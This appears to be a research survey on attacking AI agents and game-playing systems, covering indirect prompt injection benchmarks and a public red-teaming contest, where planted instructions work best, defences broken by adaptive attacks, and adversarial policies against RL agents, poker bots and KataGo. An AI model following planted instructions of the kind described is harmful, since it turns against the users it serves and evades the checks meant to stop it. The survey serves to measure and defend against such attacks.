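Guo and colleagues listed the possible places in advance, whereas Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, had language models build the environments and find the places. The models write each environment as a working program, with stored data and tools that read or change that data. A search then looks for text fields, such as a comment on an order, that an attacker could write to and the agent could later read, and discards those the agent doesn't reach in a normal run. The final benchmark has 87 tasks in 28 environments, with 512 tools and an average of about 16 steps per task.

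Mou and colleagues tested timing by keeping the style of attack fixed and planting the instruction at the earliest point the agent would read, the second earliest or a random one. Attacks planted earlier in the task succeeded more often. To test position, they planted the instruction in the last text field of a tool's reply, the second-to-last or a random one. Later fields worked better.

The result for position agrees with that of Guo and colleagues. In their tool-use testbed, GPT-4o followed 51% of the instructions at the end of a text and 40% of those at the start. For GPT-5.4, the rates in office work were 5.7% at the end and 2.3% at the start, but in coding they were almost equal, at 13.0% and 12.6%. Guo and colleagues suggest that text at the end has more influence because the agent reads it just before it acts.

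The result for timing is harder to interpret because the earliest field and a later one usually belong to different tools, so they differ in place as well as time. Guo and colleagues separated the two in one office task by rewriting the request so that the agent read four applications in each of the 24 possible orders. Over 1,440 runs with GPT-5.4, the success rates for an instruction in the first, second, third and fourth application were 6.8%, 3.5%, 5.4% and 4.9%. The margins of error overlap, so reading order had no clear effect, but the test covered only one task and had too few successes to rule out a moderate effect.

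An instruction planted late can also fail because the agent finishes before reaching it. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) counted these cases separately. GPT-4o-mini attempted 20 short tasks, each designed to need three tool calls, with an instruction planted in the reply to one of its calls.

| Call with the instruction | Success rate | Runs that ended too early | Followed, out of runs that got that far |
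|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 60% | 2 of 20 | 12 of 18 |
| 2nd | 20% | 13 of 20 | 4 of 7 |
| 3rd | 10% | 13 of 20 | 2 of 7 |
| 4th | 0% | 16 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| 5th | 0% | 19 of 20 | 0 of 1 |

Most of the fall between the first and second calls comes from runs that ended too early. The last column also falls, but seven runs are too few to tell whether the agent became harder to mislead. GPT-4o-mini is also an old model, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the instruction in the same tests.

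ToolHazard's tasks are longer, and its search keeps only places that the agent reads in a normal run, so runs that finish early should matter less. Its results are direct evidence that early injection points are more dangerous in these environments, but not that earliness itself is the cause. The environments are also simulations, which Mou and colleagues describe as suitable for stress tests but not for estimating risk in a real company's systems.

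*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 644 test cases for attacks that develop over many steps, whereas Guo and colleagues' tests and ToolHazard's don't spread an attack over several places. In one type of attack, the user asks a shopping agent for low prices, and a series of product descriptions gradually shifts the agent's attention to particular brands. Each description looks harmless, and only the combination changes what the agent buys. Each place would therefore appear safe in a test that plants one text at a time, just as a test of single agents would miss the two medics in the earlier example.

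### A contest with 272,000 attempts

A public contest tests wordings that researchers may not have thought of. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and the British and US governments' AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (about 3%). The 41 scenarios involved agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen.

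A successful attack usually had to cause a specific harmful action and keep the agent's final reply from revealing it. In one scenario, the attacker controlled a marketing email in the user's inbox. The goal was to make the agent mark an urgent message about a contract as read and leave it out of its summary.

The participants couldn't see the models' weights or even their names, but they could see the conversation so far, the tools the agent had used and the exact action they had to cause. They could also watch the agent respond and then try again. Real attackers seldom know this much. However, the organisers fixed where the planted text went, and the agent had only one turn to respond, so the contest tested people's skill at wording an attack but not at choosing where or when to make it.

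Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% of about 19,600 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Results also differed greatly between scenarios. In the main rounds, participants found at least one successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios, but on Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13. The risk to Opus was uneven even across scenarios. If the roughly 60 successful attacks on it had fallen at random, only about seven scenarios would have had none, instead of 24.

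The number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of successful attacks. But many of those attacks were similar. One group of 63 nearly identical texts from one participant worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The contest removed only exact duplicates, so there were fewer separate weaknesses than the 8,648 successes.

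Dziemian and colleagues then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. An attacker who can't practise on the victim may therefore do better by practising on the most robust model available than on an easy one. But participants sometimes reused attacks from one model on another during the contest, which may make attacks seem to transfer better than they otherwise would.

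*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest, held in spring 2025, that also let people talk to the agents directly. Its overall success rate is therefore less useful as a measure of indirect injection. The indirect contest has continued with new scenarios, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds up to August 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes an edition that began in October with $300,000 in prizes. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that models had become much more robust, and that fewer people now had both the skill and the will to attack them. Lower success rates in later rounds could therefore reflect less skilled attackers as well as more robust models.

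### What defenders can learn

A tester who plants instructions in only one place can badly underestimate the risk. When the instruction was to list all project files, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 19% of the time in code files and 86% of the time in the README. The average over the four kinds of file was 49%, but an attacker who knows the pattern can get the highest rate by choosing where to plant the instruction. Testers should therefore report the place where attacks succeeded most often, and measure again for each new agent.

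Protecting only the most vulnerable places has limited benefit because attackers can use others. If the owner of this agent screened both documentation files perfectly, an attacker could move the instruction to a data file and still succeed 30% of the time. Rashidi's suggestion of screening only the first tool reply has the same weakness. It would have stopped 12 of the 18 successful attacks in that experiment, but the other six came in later replies, and attackers who knew about the defence would plant more of their instructions there.

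Vendors have begun to treat some places that agents trusted as untrusted. Coding agents often look for standing instructions in a file called AGENTS.md, which can be part of the project they are working on. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that researchers used this file to plant lasting instructions for OpenAI's Codex. In response, OpenAI tightened how Codex works with repositories and documented the file as untrusted input. This case is difficult because the file's whole purpose is to tell the agent what to do.

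Mou and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when tools returned free text than when they returned structured data with labelled fields. They suggest that the labels help the agent identify where data begins and ends. Switching to structured data reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, and an owner can do it without retraining the model.

Owners who have the weights can try to intervene inside the model. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested a small change to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The change lowered attack success by 50 to 56 percentage points when applied just before the agent acted or at the planted text, but by only about one point when applied at a randomly chosen position in the text. So the success of a defence, like that of an attack, can depend heavily on where it is applied.

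Training on simulated attacks can also help. Mou and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B in 60 environments that were not in their benchmark. Attack success fell from 36% to 18% on the benchmark and from 29% to 18% on AgentDojo, a set of tests by other researchers, while the model completed more of its normal tasks. But Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times over. The group of 63 texts in the contest is an example of such repetition.

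Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training the model isn't enough and recommend limiting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted text from controlling its actions. After a system withstood 6,000 injection attempts, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that a more skilled attacker might still get through, and similarly advised against using agents in production where an injection could do irreversible damage.

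## Simple attacks compared with learned, exact and human ones

Random noise is the easiest attack on an agent's observations, so a more elaborate attack should at least do more damage than noise of the same size. Several early attacks on game-playing agents barely did. Later comparisons with learned attackers, exact solutions and human players better show how much damage a simple attack can miss.

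### Random noise as a baseline

*Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019) tested an attacker that could watch the victim play but knew nothing about the victim's network or training method and couldn't practise in the game. The researchers recorded 500 games and trained a surrogate that predicted the victim's next action with 86% to 97% accuracy, depending on the game. They used the surrogate to calculate perturbations with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and with a version that repeats the calculation several times.

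The victims played Pong, Space Invaders and Cartpole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole. In Cartpole, the calculated perturbations changed the victim's action more often than random noise of the same size. But they didn't lower the score significantly more than the noise did in any of the three games. The researchers point out that one wrong action seldom does much harm, and the attacker didn't try to choose a harmful one. The surrogate may also have become less accurate once the attack pushed the victim into unrecorded situations.

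Calculated perturbations were more useful for another goal, changing one particular action several steps later. Zhao and colleagues call this a time-bomb attack, and give the example of someone who wants a truck to crash only after they have had time to get away.

The attacks in these tests were also fairly strong. Defeating the Pong agent took a change of about 1% of the brightness range per pixel, if spread evenly over the image, and defeating the Space Invaders agent took about 5%. Noise does much less harm when the budget is smaller.

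### A director and an actor

The learned attackers described earlier mostly learned when to attack. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, trained an attacker called PA-AD that acts at every step and learns what to change. PA-AD avoids the huge choice among forged images, which Russo and Proutiere called intractable, by dividing the work between two parts:

- The director looks at the true state and chooses how the victim's action probabilities should change. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so this is a much smaller choice.
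- The actor searches for a permitted image that changes the probabilities in that way.

In symbols, if the director chooses the direction d, the actor's task is to

maximise ‖π(s̃) − π(s)‖ over permitted forgeries s̃ for which π(s̃) − π(s) points in direction d.

Suppose the victim goes left, stays or goes right with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The director chooses the direction (−1, 0, +1), which shifts probability from left to right. If one permitted image gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 and another gives 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the actor uses the second because it shifts more probability. The director learns by trial and error which directions do the most harm over the whole run. If the victim always takes its top-ranked action, the director instead chooses an action, and the actor tries to make the victim take it.

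The researchers prove that at least one optimal attack always pushes as far as possible, so the actor can do the same without ruling out an optimal attack. They also prove that the best possible director, combined with this actor, produces an optimal attack. This proof assumes that the actor solves its search problem exactly and that the director learns its best policy, neither of which is guaranteed in practice. PA-AD also needs white-box access to the victim's network.

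SA-RL, an earlier learned attacker, chooses the forged observation directly. The best solution to its training problem is an optimal attack, but training does not always find that solution. With as many training steps as PA-AD, SA-RL did about as little damage in Atari games as random noise. The following scores are for DQN victims.

| Game | No attack | Random noise | MinBest with momentum | MinQ | MaxDiff | SA-RL | PA-AD |
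|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 96 | 95 | 52 | 88 | 95 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 21 | 21 | −14 | 14 | 15 | 20 | −21 |
| Road Runner | 46,278 | 44,725 | 15,823 | 5,765 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 10,650 | 8,177 | 2,337 | 6,468 | 5,718 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 1,623 | 1,650 | 775 | 938 | 869 | 1,693 | 256 |

The three columns after random noise are for simple rules that consider only the current step. MinBest makes the victim's preferred action less likely, MinQ pushes the victim towards the action with the lowest Q-value, and MaxDiff changes the action probabilities as much as possible.

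The researchers tested 13 combinations of game and victim and gave every attack the same budget. The best simple rule did between 57% and almost 100% as much damage as PA-AD, with a median of 88%. But no single rule was best every time. MaxDiff took only 1 point from the Boxing agent, yet it was the best simple rule against another Seaquest agent, whose score fell from 1,752 to 46. A tester who tries several simple rules and reports the worst result will usually come much closer to matching PA-AD's damage than one who picks a single rule in advance.

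These budgets were far smaller than those in Zhao and colleagues' tests, which helps explain why noise had so little effect here. In Pong, each pixel could change by at most 0.0002 of the brightness range, about a fiftieth of the average change that defeated their Pong agent. In 12 of the 13 combinations, the limit was less than one step on a scale of 256 shades. Rounding would remove such a change from an ordinary image file, so the attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the agent's software.

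### Victims trained to resist attacks

Simple rules miss much more of the damage an attack could do when training has made the victim harder to attack. The researchers tested this on four simulated robots, including the four-legged Ant. The Robust SARSA attack in the table pushes the victim towards actions with the lowest value under the attacker's own estimate.

| Ant's training | No attack | Random noise | MaxDiff | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
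|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Penalty for reacting to small changes (SA-PPO) | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Alternating with an SA-RL attacker (ATLA-PPO) | 5,359 | 5,366 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Alternating with a PA-AD attacker | 5,469 | 5,496 | 5,328 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

A simple attack can make a defence look much better than it is. Under the Robust SARSA attack, training against SA-RL raised Ant's score from 268 to 4,136, close to its normal score, but PA-AD still cut the same robot's score to 220. Across the four robots with ordinary training, the best simple rule did 66% to 85% as much damage as the best learned attack. It did less than 40% as much for six of the eight robots trained by the methods in the second and third rows.

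PA-AD is the strongest attack in most tests, but not against every victim. After training against PA-AD, the one-legged robot Hopper scored 3,449 without an attack, 2,521 under PA-AD and 1,529 under SA-RL.

### Learning from recorded attacks

The Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer (AAT), published in February 2026, also takes its own earlier perturbations into account. It is a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, and it looks at the last 5, 10 and 20 steps to choose the next perturbation. It learns from recordings of earlier attacks and favours perturbations with a high advantage A, meaning that they did more harm than expected. To limit the effect of overestimates, it replaces A with

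A / (1 + λ|A|).

With λ = 1, an advantage of 0.01 hardly changes, but an advantage of 100 becomes 0.99.

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* shows that AAT, a learned attacker, depends heavily on recordings of effective attacks. A DQN agent normally scored 2,385 in Seaquest. After learning from simple FGSM attacks that had removed more than 80% of the victim's reward, AAT lowered this score to 360. After learning from random attacks, it lowered the score only to 2,326.

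The paper reports that AAT's gain over the earlier reward-based baseline is about 3%. Reward-based attackers, such as PA-AD, learn from the victim's reward. The results for two of the four Breakout victims illustrate such a gain.

| Attack | DQN, white-box | DQN, black-box | PPO, white-box | PPO, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 355.8 | 355.8 | 426.6 | 426.6 |
| FGSM | 34.3 | 118.3 | 40.6 | 130.3 |
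| Preference rule | 57.7 | 68.3 | 44.4 | 69.2 |
| PA-AD | 46.4 | 98.5 | 65.7 | 99.9 |
| AdvRL-GAN (learned) | 32.4 | 40.6 | 38.2 | 48.2 |
| TSGE (learned) | 6.4 | 43.7 | 34.3 | 89.4 |
| AAT | 6.6 | 28.3 | 6.9 | 20.2 |

With white-box access, AAT did on average 3% more damage across the four victims than the best earlier reward-based attack on each. It was no better against the DQN agent and did 7% more damage to the PPO agent. The earlier attack had already removed 92% of the PPO agent's score, so the difference in damage is small even though the agent scored 34.3 under that attack and 6.9 under AAT.

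In the black-box tests, every attacker used a substitute policy in place of the victim. Nearly all the attacks did less damage, and their results varied more from run to run, with standard deviations rising from between 3 and 6 points to between 4 and 11. The researchers attribute this increased variation to differences between the substitute and the victim. The ranking of the attacks also changed. FGSM did more damage than the preference rule to all four victims with white-box access, but with black-box access both FGSM and PA-AD did less damage than the preference rule to all four.

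Even with the same white-box access, PA-AD did less damage here than FGSM to all four Breakout victims, whereas it beat every simple rule in the Atari tests in the paper that introduced it. The two papers used different victims and budgets, and each group may have tuned its own attack more carefully than the attacks it compared against.

The results agree more closely for victims trained to resist attacks. A DQN agent with such training scored 17.9 in Pong. Its score stayed at 15 or above under FGSM, the value rule and the preference rule, but fell to −4.7 under PA-AD and −10.2 under AAT.

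Simple attacks can also be slower to run than learned ones. Once trained, AAT took about 2 milliseconds to produce a perturbation in Breakout, while FGSM, which had to calculate gradients each time, took about 8.

### A lower bound in poker

Nobody knows the best attack for any of these Atari games or robots, so the results only rank attacks against each other. Poker is a more informative test because some versions are small enough to solve exactly. In game theory, a program's exploitability is how much a best response wins against it, beyond what perfect play would guarantee. Two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and researchers can barely compute a best response. The no-limit version, in which players choose how much to bet, can have more than 10¹⁶⁰, which is too many to compute one.

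For no-limit poker, Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced the local best response. It keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 two-card hands that the opponent might hold and updates these probabilities after every action. To choose its own action, it looks one move ahead and assumes that after any immediate fold, both players will check or call until the end of the hand. If w is the chance of winning and c is the cost of calling, then

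value of calling = w × pot − (1 − w) × c

value of adding a bet a = f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + a) − (1 − w′) × (c + a)]

where f is the chance that the opponent folds and w′ is the chance of winning if it doesn't. Folding has value 0. Suppose the pot is 10, calling is free and w is 0.4. Calling is then worth 4. If a bet of 10 makes the opponent fold half the time and leaves a 30% chance of winning otherwise, it is worth 5 + 0.5 × (6 − 7) = 4.5, so the rule bets.

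The local best response plays legal poker, so its average winnings can't exceed those of a true best response and therefore give a lower bound on exploitability. But the method needs to query the opponent's action probabilities for every possible hand, which an ordinary player can't do.

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from a yearly computer poker competition, including the second- and third-placed programs of 2016. They measured losses in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. The best three programs in 2016 had finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of each other. The local best response won more than 3 big blinds per hand against each of the four programs, which would have lost only 0.75 per hand by always folding. So a program can do very well against its usual rivals and still be extremely easy to exploit.

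The same rule could also give a very poor estimate. Against the program Slumbot, it won 0.76 big blinds per hand when it could choose from 56 bets in all four betting rounds. When it could only check or call in the first two rounds, it won 3.76. When it could bet in every round, it bet too early and missed the larger gains available later.

A fifth program tracked every card exactly but planned for only a few bet sizes. When the local best response used the same bet sizes, it lost 0.54 big blinds per hand, while an exact best response would have won 0.09, so the local best response had a regret of 0.63. When it used bet sizes the program had not planned for, it won 2.40 big blinds per hand.

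### Learning a best response

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) replaced the poker-specific estimate with a neural network. Its attacker combines this network with a search through possible continuations, and both use the opponent's policy to predict its replies. The attacker trains by repeatedly playing the same frozen opponent, and its winnings again give a lower bound on exploitability.

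In Leduc poker, a very small card game, the learned attacker found 86% of the exact exploitability of an opponent that played at random and 93% of a trained agent's. In Liar's Dice, the figures were 94% and 97%. A version that stored its estimates in a table instead of a network found more than 97% of the random player's exploitability in both games.

The researchers then compared the learned and local best responses in a much larger poker game. They chose opponents with such simple habits that the exact answer was still known. The results are in big blinds:

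| Opponent | Exact | Learned best response | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The local best response assumes that its opponent will call until the end. The second opponent does this, so the rule found 99% of the possible winnings against it. Against the random player, the assumption is wrong and looking one move ahead isn't enough, so the rule found 65%.

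Exact calculation takes much less computation when it is possible. Computing an exact best response in Leduc poker took 30 microseconds, while the learned version took 150 seconds. For chess and Go, the researchers used 68 specialised processors for a day.

A learned attacker can also fail to find a weakness that exists. Timbers and colleagues attacked their own version of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing itself. In chess, the attacker learned to beat a version from early in training but not the later ones. The researchers think it never won a game against the stronger versions and so had no successes to learn from. In Go, the attacker found a weakness in how the program handled the end of the game. Human players would have removed the attacker's dead stones before counting and declared AlphaZero the winner, but under the computer rules the stones stayed on the board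 and AlphaZero lost.

### Opponents who sometimes make mistakes

A quantal opponent plays good actions more often than bad ones, but doesn't always play the best one. In the most common version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff). With λ = 0 the opponent plays at random, and as λ grows it approaches perfect play. Economists and security researchers use this model to predict human behaviour.

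*Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) proves that finding the best strategy against an opponent who knows the attacker's strategy but responds to it imperfectly is NP-hard in games with several moves and hidden information, even if the game is zero-sum. The proof starts from the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two piles with equal sums. The attacker divides the numbers secretly, the opponent picks a pile, and the attacker earns its total. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8, equal piles earn the attacker 8 either way. Piles of 3 and 13 earn less on average, because the opponent usually picks the smaller pile. Finding the best strategy therefore also finds an equal division whenever there is one. The full proof adds a side game that stops the attacker from splitting a number between the piles.

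One shortcut is to find a best response to the opponent's current behaviour, ignoring how the opponent will react to a change. Even this is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game, and nobody knows an efficient method for that. The resulting strategy can also earn less than an equilibrium strategy.

The researchers therefore compared several heuristics. In small games, gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the strategy in whichever direction raises its payoff, worked best against the quantal opponent, but it was too slow for larger games. A faster method, restricted quantal response, trains against an opponent that is quantal part of the time and perfectly rational the rest. They tested it on a version of the bidding card game Goofspiel with almost 100 million possible histories.

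| Strategy | Gain against the quantal opponent | Possible loss to a perfect opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate equilibrium | 1.19 | 0.12 |
| Best response to current behaviour | 2.36 | 4.05 |
| Restricted quantal response | 2.41 | 3.85 |

The restricted response doubled the equilibrium strategy's gain, but it exposed the attacker to much larger losses if the opponent was better than expected. Gradient ascent couldn't handle a game this large, so there was no stronger result to compare the restricted response with.

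A shallow search can miss mistakes that the opponent makes later. The simplest example in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) is a game of Battleships on a 2-by-2 grid with one single-square ship each. The opponent always shoots at the top-left square last, so the best attack is to hide the ship there. An earlier method used a model of the opponent for the next few moves but assumed perfect play after that. It earned 0.25, no more than perfect play guarantees, when its search included one or two opponent moves, and the maximum of 1 when it included three.

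The new method also uses the opponent model to estimate what happens after the search stops, and it earned 1 at every depth. In Leduc poker, it won 4.2 instead of 1 against an opponent that played badly late in the hand. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, it won 2.54 on average instead of 2.48. The shallow search did much worse only when the opponent's important mistakes came late.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

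*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training, it could run KataGo's network on any position, but it couldn't see the weights. The researchers call this gray-box access, and anyone who can run a copy of the program has it.

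The attacker started with a random network and played against KataGo instead of itself. When it searched for a move, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. So that the attacker would not lose every game, the researchers started with early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved. They then let KataGo examine more positions before each move.

The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early. KataGo surrounded most of the board but left a few of the attacker's stones there, so it got no points for that territory under the computer rules. The attacker then passed too, ending the game, and won with a small corner of its own. This attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

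The researchers blocked this trick by preventing KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the defended version. They then trained a second attacker against that version, with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The second attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at 99% until one move before the capture.

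| KataGo version | Positions examined per move | Second attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| With the passing defence | None (no search) | 100% |
| With the passing defence | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 72% |

When KataGo examines 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best human players. Examining 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer, so extra search wasn't a practical defence against the attacker. The attacker lost to human amateurs because it had learned to beat KataGo, not to play Go well.

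The researchers also wrote several simple attacks by hand. One won almost half its games as white against the original KataGo, but none worked well against the version with the passing defence. As with the robots, a defence that stopped the simple attacks left a serious weakness that a learned attacker could find. Many Go players had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

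### From a trained attacker to a human one

After the training revealed the ring attack, a person could carry it out without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The researcher even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. A human professional given that head start would almost never lose. Other people have since used the attack to beat several other leading Go programs.

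The trained attacker transferred poorly. It won 6.1% of games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, because it still predicted its opponents' replies as if they were KataGo. The human player beat Leela Zero even when that program examined 100,000 positions per move. A person could apply the general idea to a program that played differently, without access to that program's network.

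In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the existing attacker won none of its 50 games against a new version that examined 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against versions with this defence, for the equivalent of 1,155 days on one graphics processor. It won 47% of games against the May version when that version examined 4,096 positions per move and 17.5% when it examined 100,000, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way. Each gain in win rate took more computation than it had against the undefended program, so the researchers think that much more defensive training of this kind might eventually make exploiting KataGo require too much computation.

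## How to judge an attack rule whose success depends on context

A successful attack proves that the victim has a weakness, but a failed one proves much less, because a different attack might have worked. For example, KataGo's passing defence stopped the attacker it was designed for but not one trained against the defence.

Let D(r) be the average damage that rule r does, and D* the average damage of the optimal attack with the same access and budget. Then

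D* ≥ D(r) for every rule r.

A tester who tries six rules learns that D* is at least the greatest damage any of them did, but not how much larger it is. To find an upper limit on D*, the tester needs a proven bound, such as Russo and Proutiere's, or has to try every possible attack.

Regret has the same limitation. Researchers seldom know D*, so they measure a rule's regret against the best attack anyone has found. A rule with zero measured regret will have some once someone finds a better attack on the same victim with the same budget.

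### The case for simple rules

Simple rules need few queries. Testing a fixed attack text takes one run of the victim. GCG, a method that uses a model's gradients to search for an effective text, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to produce a 20-token suffix, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). A tester with a simple rule can use those queries for more tasks, victims or attempts.

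Extra attempts can make a crude attack competitive with a sophisticated one. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an old chat model, 50 times each and without any disguise. With the randomness of the replies set high, the model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. An earlier study had tried 17 jailbreaks (methods for making a model comply with requests it should refuse) on the same model. The best succeeded 88% of the time with about 50 tries per request, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges (the people or programs that decide whether an attempt succeeded), so the comparison is only approximate. Many of the requests were also fairly harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Even so, a new attack is worth the extra effort only if it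 beats plain repetition.

Simple rules are also easy to repeat, so a tester can run the same attack after every update to the victim, and other people can check the result. But developers can train their models to resist well-known attacks, so a falling success rate may only show that the models now resist those particular texts.

Finally, an attacker can follow a simple rule, such as planting a standard text or disturbing every tenth observation, without weights, a surrogate or a practice environment. If such an attack works, many people could carry it out, but if it fails, the tester still doesn't know what a better-informed attacker could do. Nasr and colleagues measured how much knowledge of the defence helps an attack on MELON, which runs the agent a second time with a dummy request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. Their automated search succeeded 76% of the time without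 information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with it.

### The danger of false reassurance

The main objection to simple attack rules is that people treat a failed attack as evidence of safety. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 defences for language models, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. Those tests used fixed texts or general-purpose searches that didn't take the defence into account. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks, which change in response to how the defended model behaves, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. An adaptive search raised the success rate against one of them, Meta SecAlign, from a reported 2% to 96% on AgentDojo.

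The researchers chose the attack they expected to work best on each defence and gave it plenty of computing power. Their results therefore show that attackers can break these defences, but not that every attacker would find doing so worthwhile. The researchers accept that detectors, which screen text for attacks, can still stop unskilled attackers.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports a similar jump on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest attack that testers developed for this model succeeded 81% of the time. The testers developed the attack on one set of user tasks and measured it on others, so the jump wasn't just due to fitting the attack to the test tasks.

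Newer models resist the standard attacks much better, but a low score on one kind of attack can still be misleading. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares fixed-goal attacks with "near-target" attacks, which aim for an outcome close to what the user asked for. The following success rates are for AgentDojo.

| Model | Fixed goal, one attempt | Near-target, incorrect result, one attempt | Near-target, incorrect result, three attempts | Near-target, harmful result, one attempt |
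|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 7.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 13.7% | 32.4% | 2.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 6.2% | 16.4% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% | 16.4% | 32.2% | 4.2% |

When the attack's goal is fixed, all four models look almost equally safe. Near-target attacks that aim for an incorrect result reveal large differences, with GPT-5.6 Sol doing much worse than Kimi K3. Those that aim for a harmful result succeed far less often, so most of the newly found failures are incorrect results rather than harmful ones.

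Elaborate attacks can also give false reassurance. Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded in 69% of a selection of defences and scenarios, while a group of human attackers succeeded in all of them. A tester who relied on the search alone would have declared almost a third of them safe. The objection applies to any failed attack, but it is more serious for simple ones because they leave more possible attacks untried.

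### Six strategies against seven models

The ToolHazard benchmark shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Mou and colleagues used six strategies for presenting the planted instructions to the agent. A program checked how much of the planted task each agent carried out, so the success rates include partial successes.

| Model | Basic combined | Important template | Multi-turn | Decision hijacking | Reasoning criteria | Tool selection |
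|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 51.5% | 33.4% | 44.8% | 45.0% | **59.1%** |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.2% | 70.6% | 58.0% | 50.1% | 30.4% | **75.6%** |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 23.1% | 24.2% | 36.3% | **63.2%** | 32.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.7% | 56.1% | 46.5% | 43.2% | 32.7% | **65.9%** |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2% | 73.3% | 73.3% | **75.0%** | 40.0% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | 32.8% | 48.2% | 53.3% | 18.6% | **54.3%** |
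| Qwen3-4B | 3.7% | 36.7% | **43.2%** | 32.3% | 14.1% | 30.9% |
| Average | 3.9% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 47.9% | 34.9% | **56.0%** |

Tool selection is the best strategy on average, at 56.0%. An attacker who used the best strategy for each model would average 62.3%. To find the regret of tool selection on each model, we subtract its success rate from the highest in the row. The regret is 0 on four models, 1.7 points on DeepSeek-V3.2, 12.2 on Qwen3-4B and 30.6 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average is

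(0 + 0 + 30.6 + 0 + 1.7 + 0 + 12.2) / 7 = 6.4 points.

Always using tool selection gives a low average regret of 6.4 points, but on Gemini 3.1 Pro it achieves only about half of the best known success rate. Reasoning criteria, the strategy that works best on that model, is the second-worst on average.

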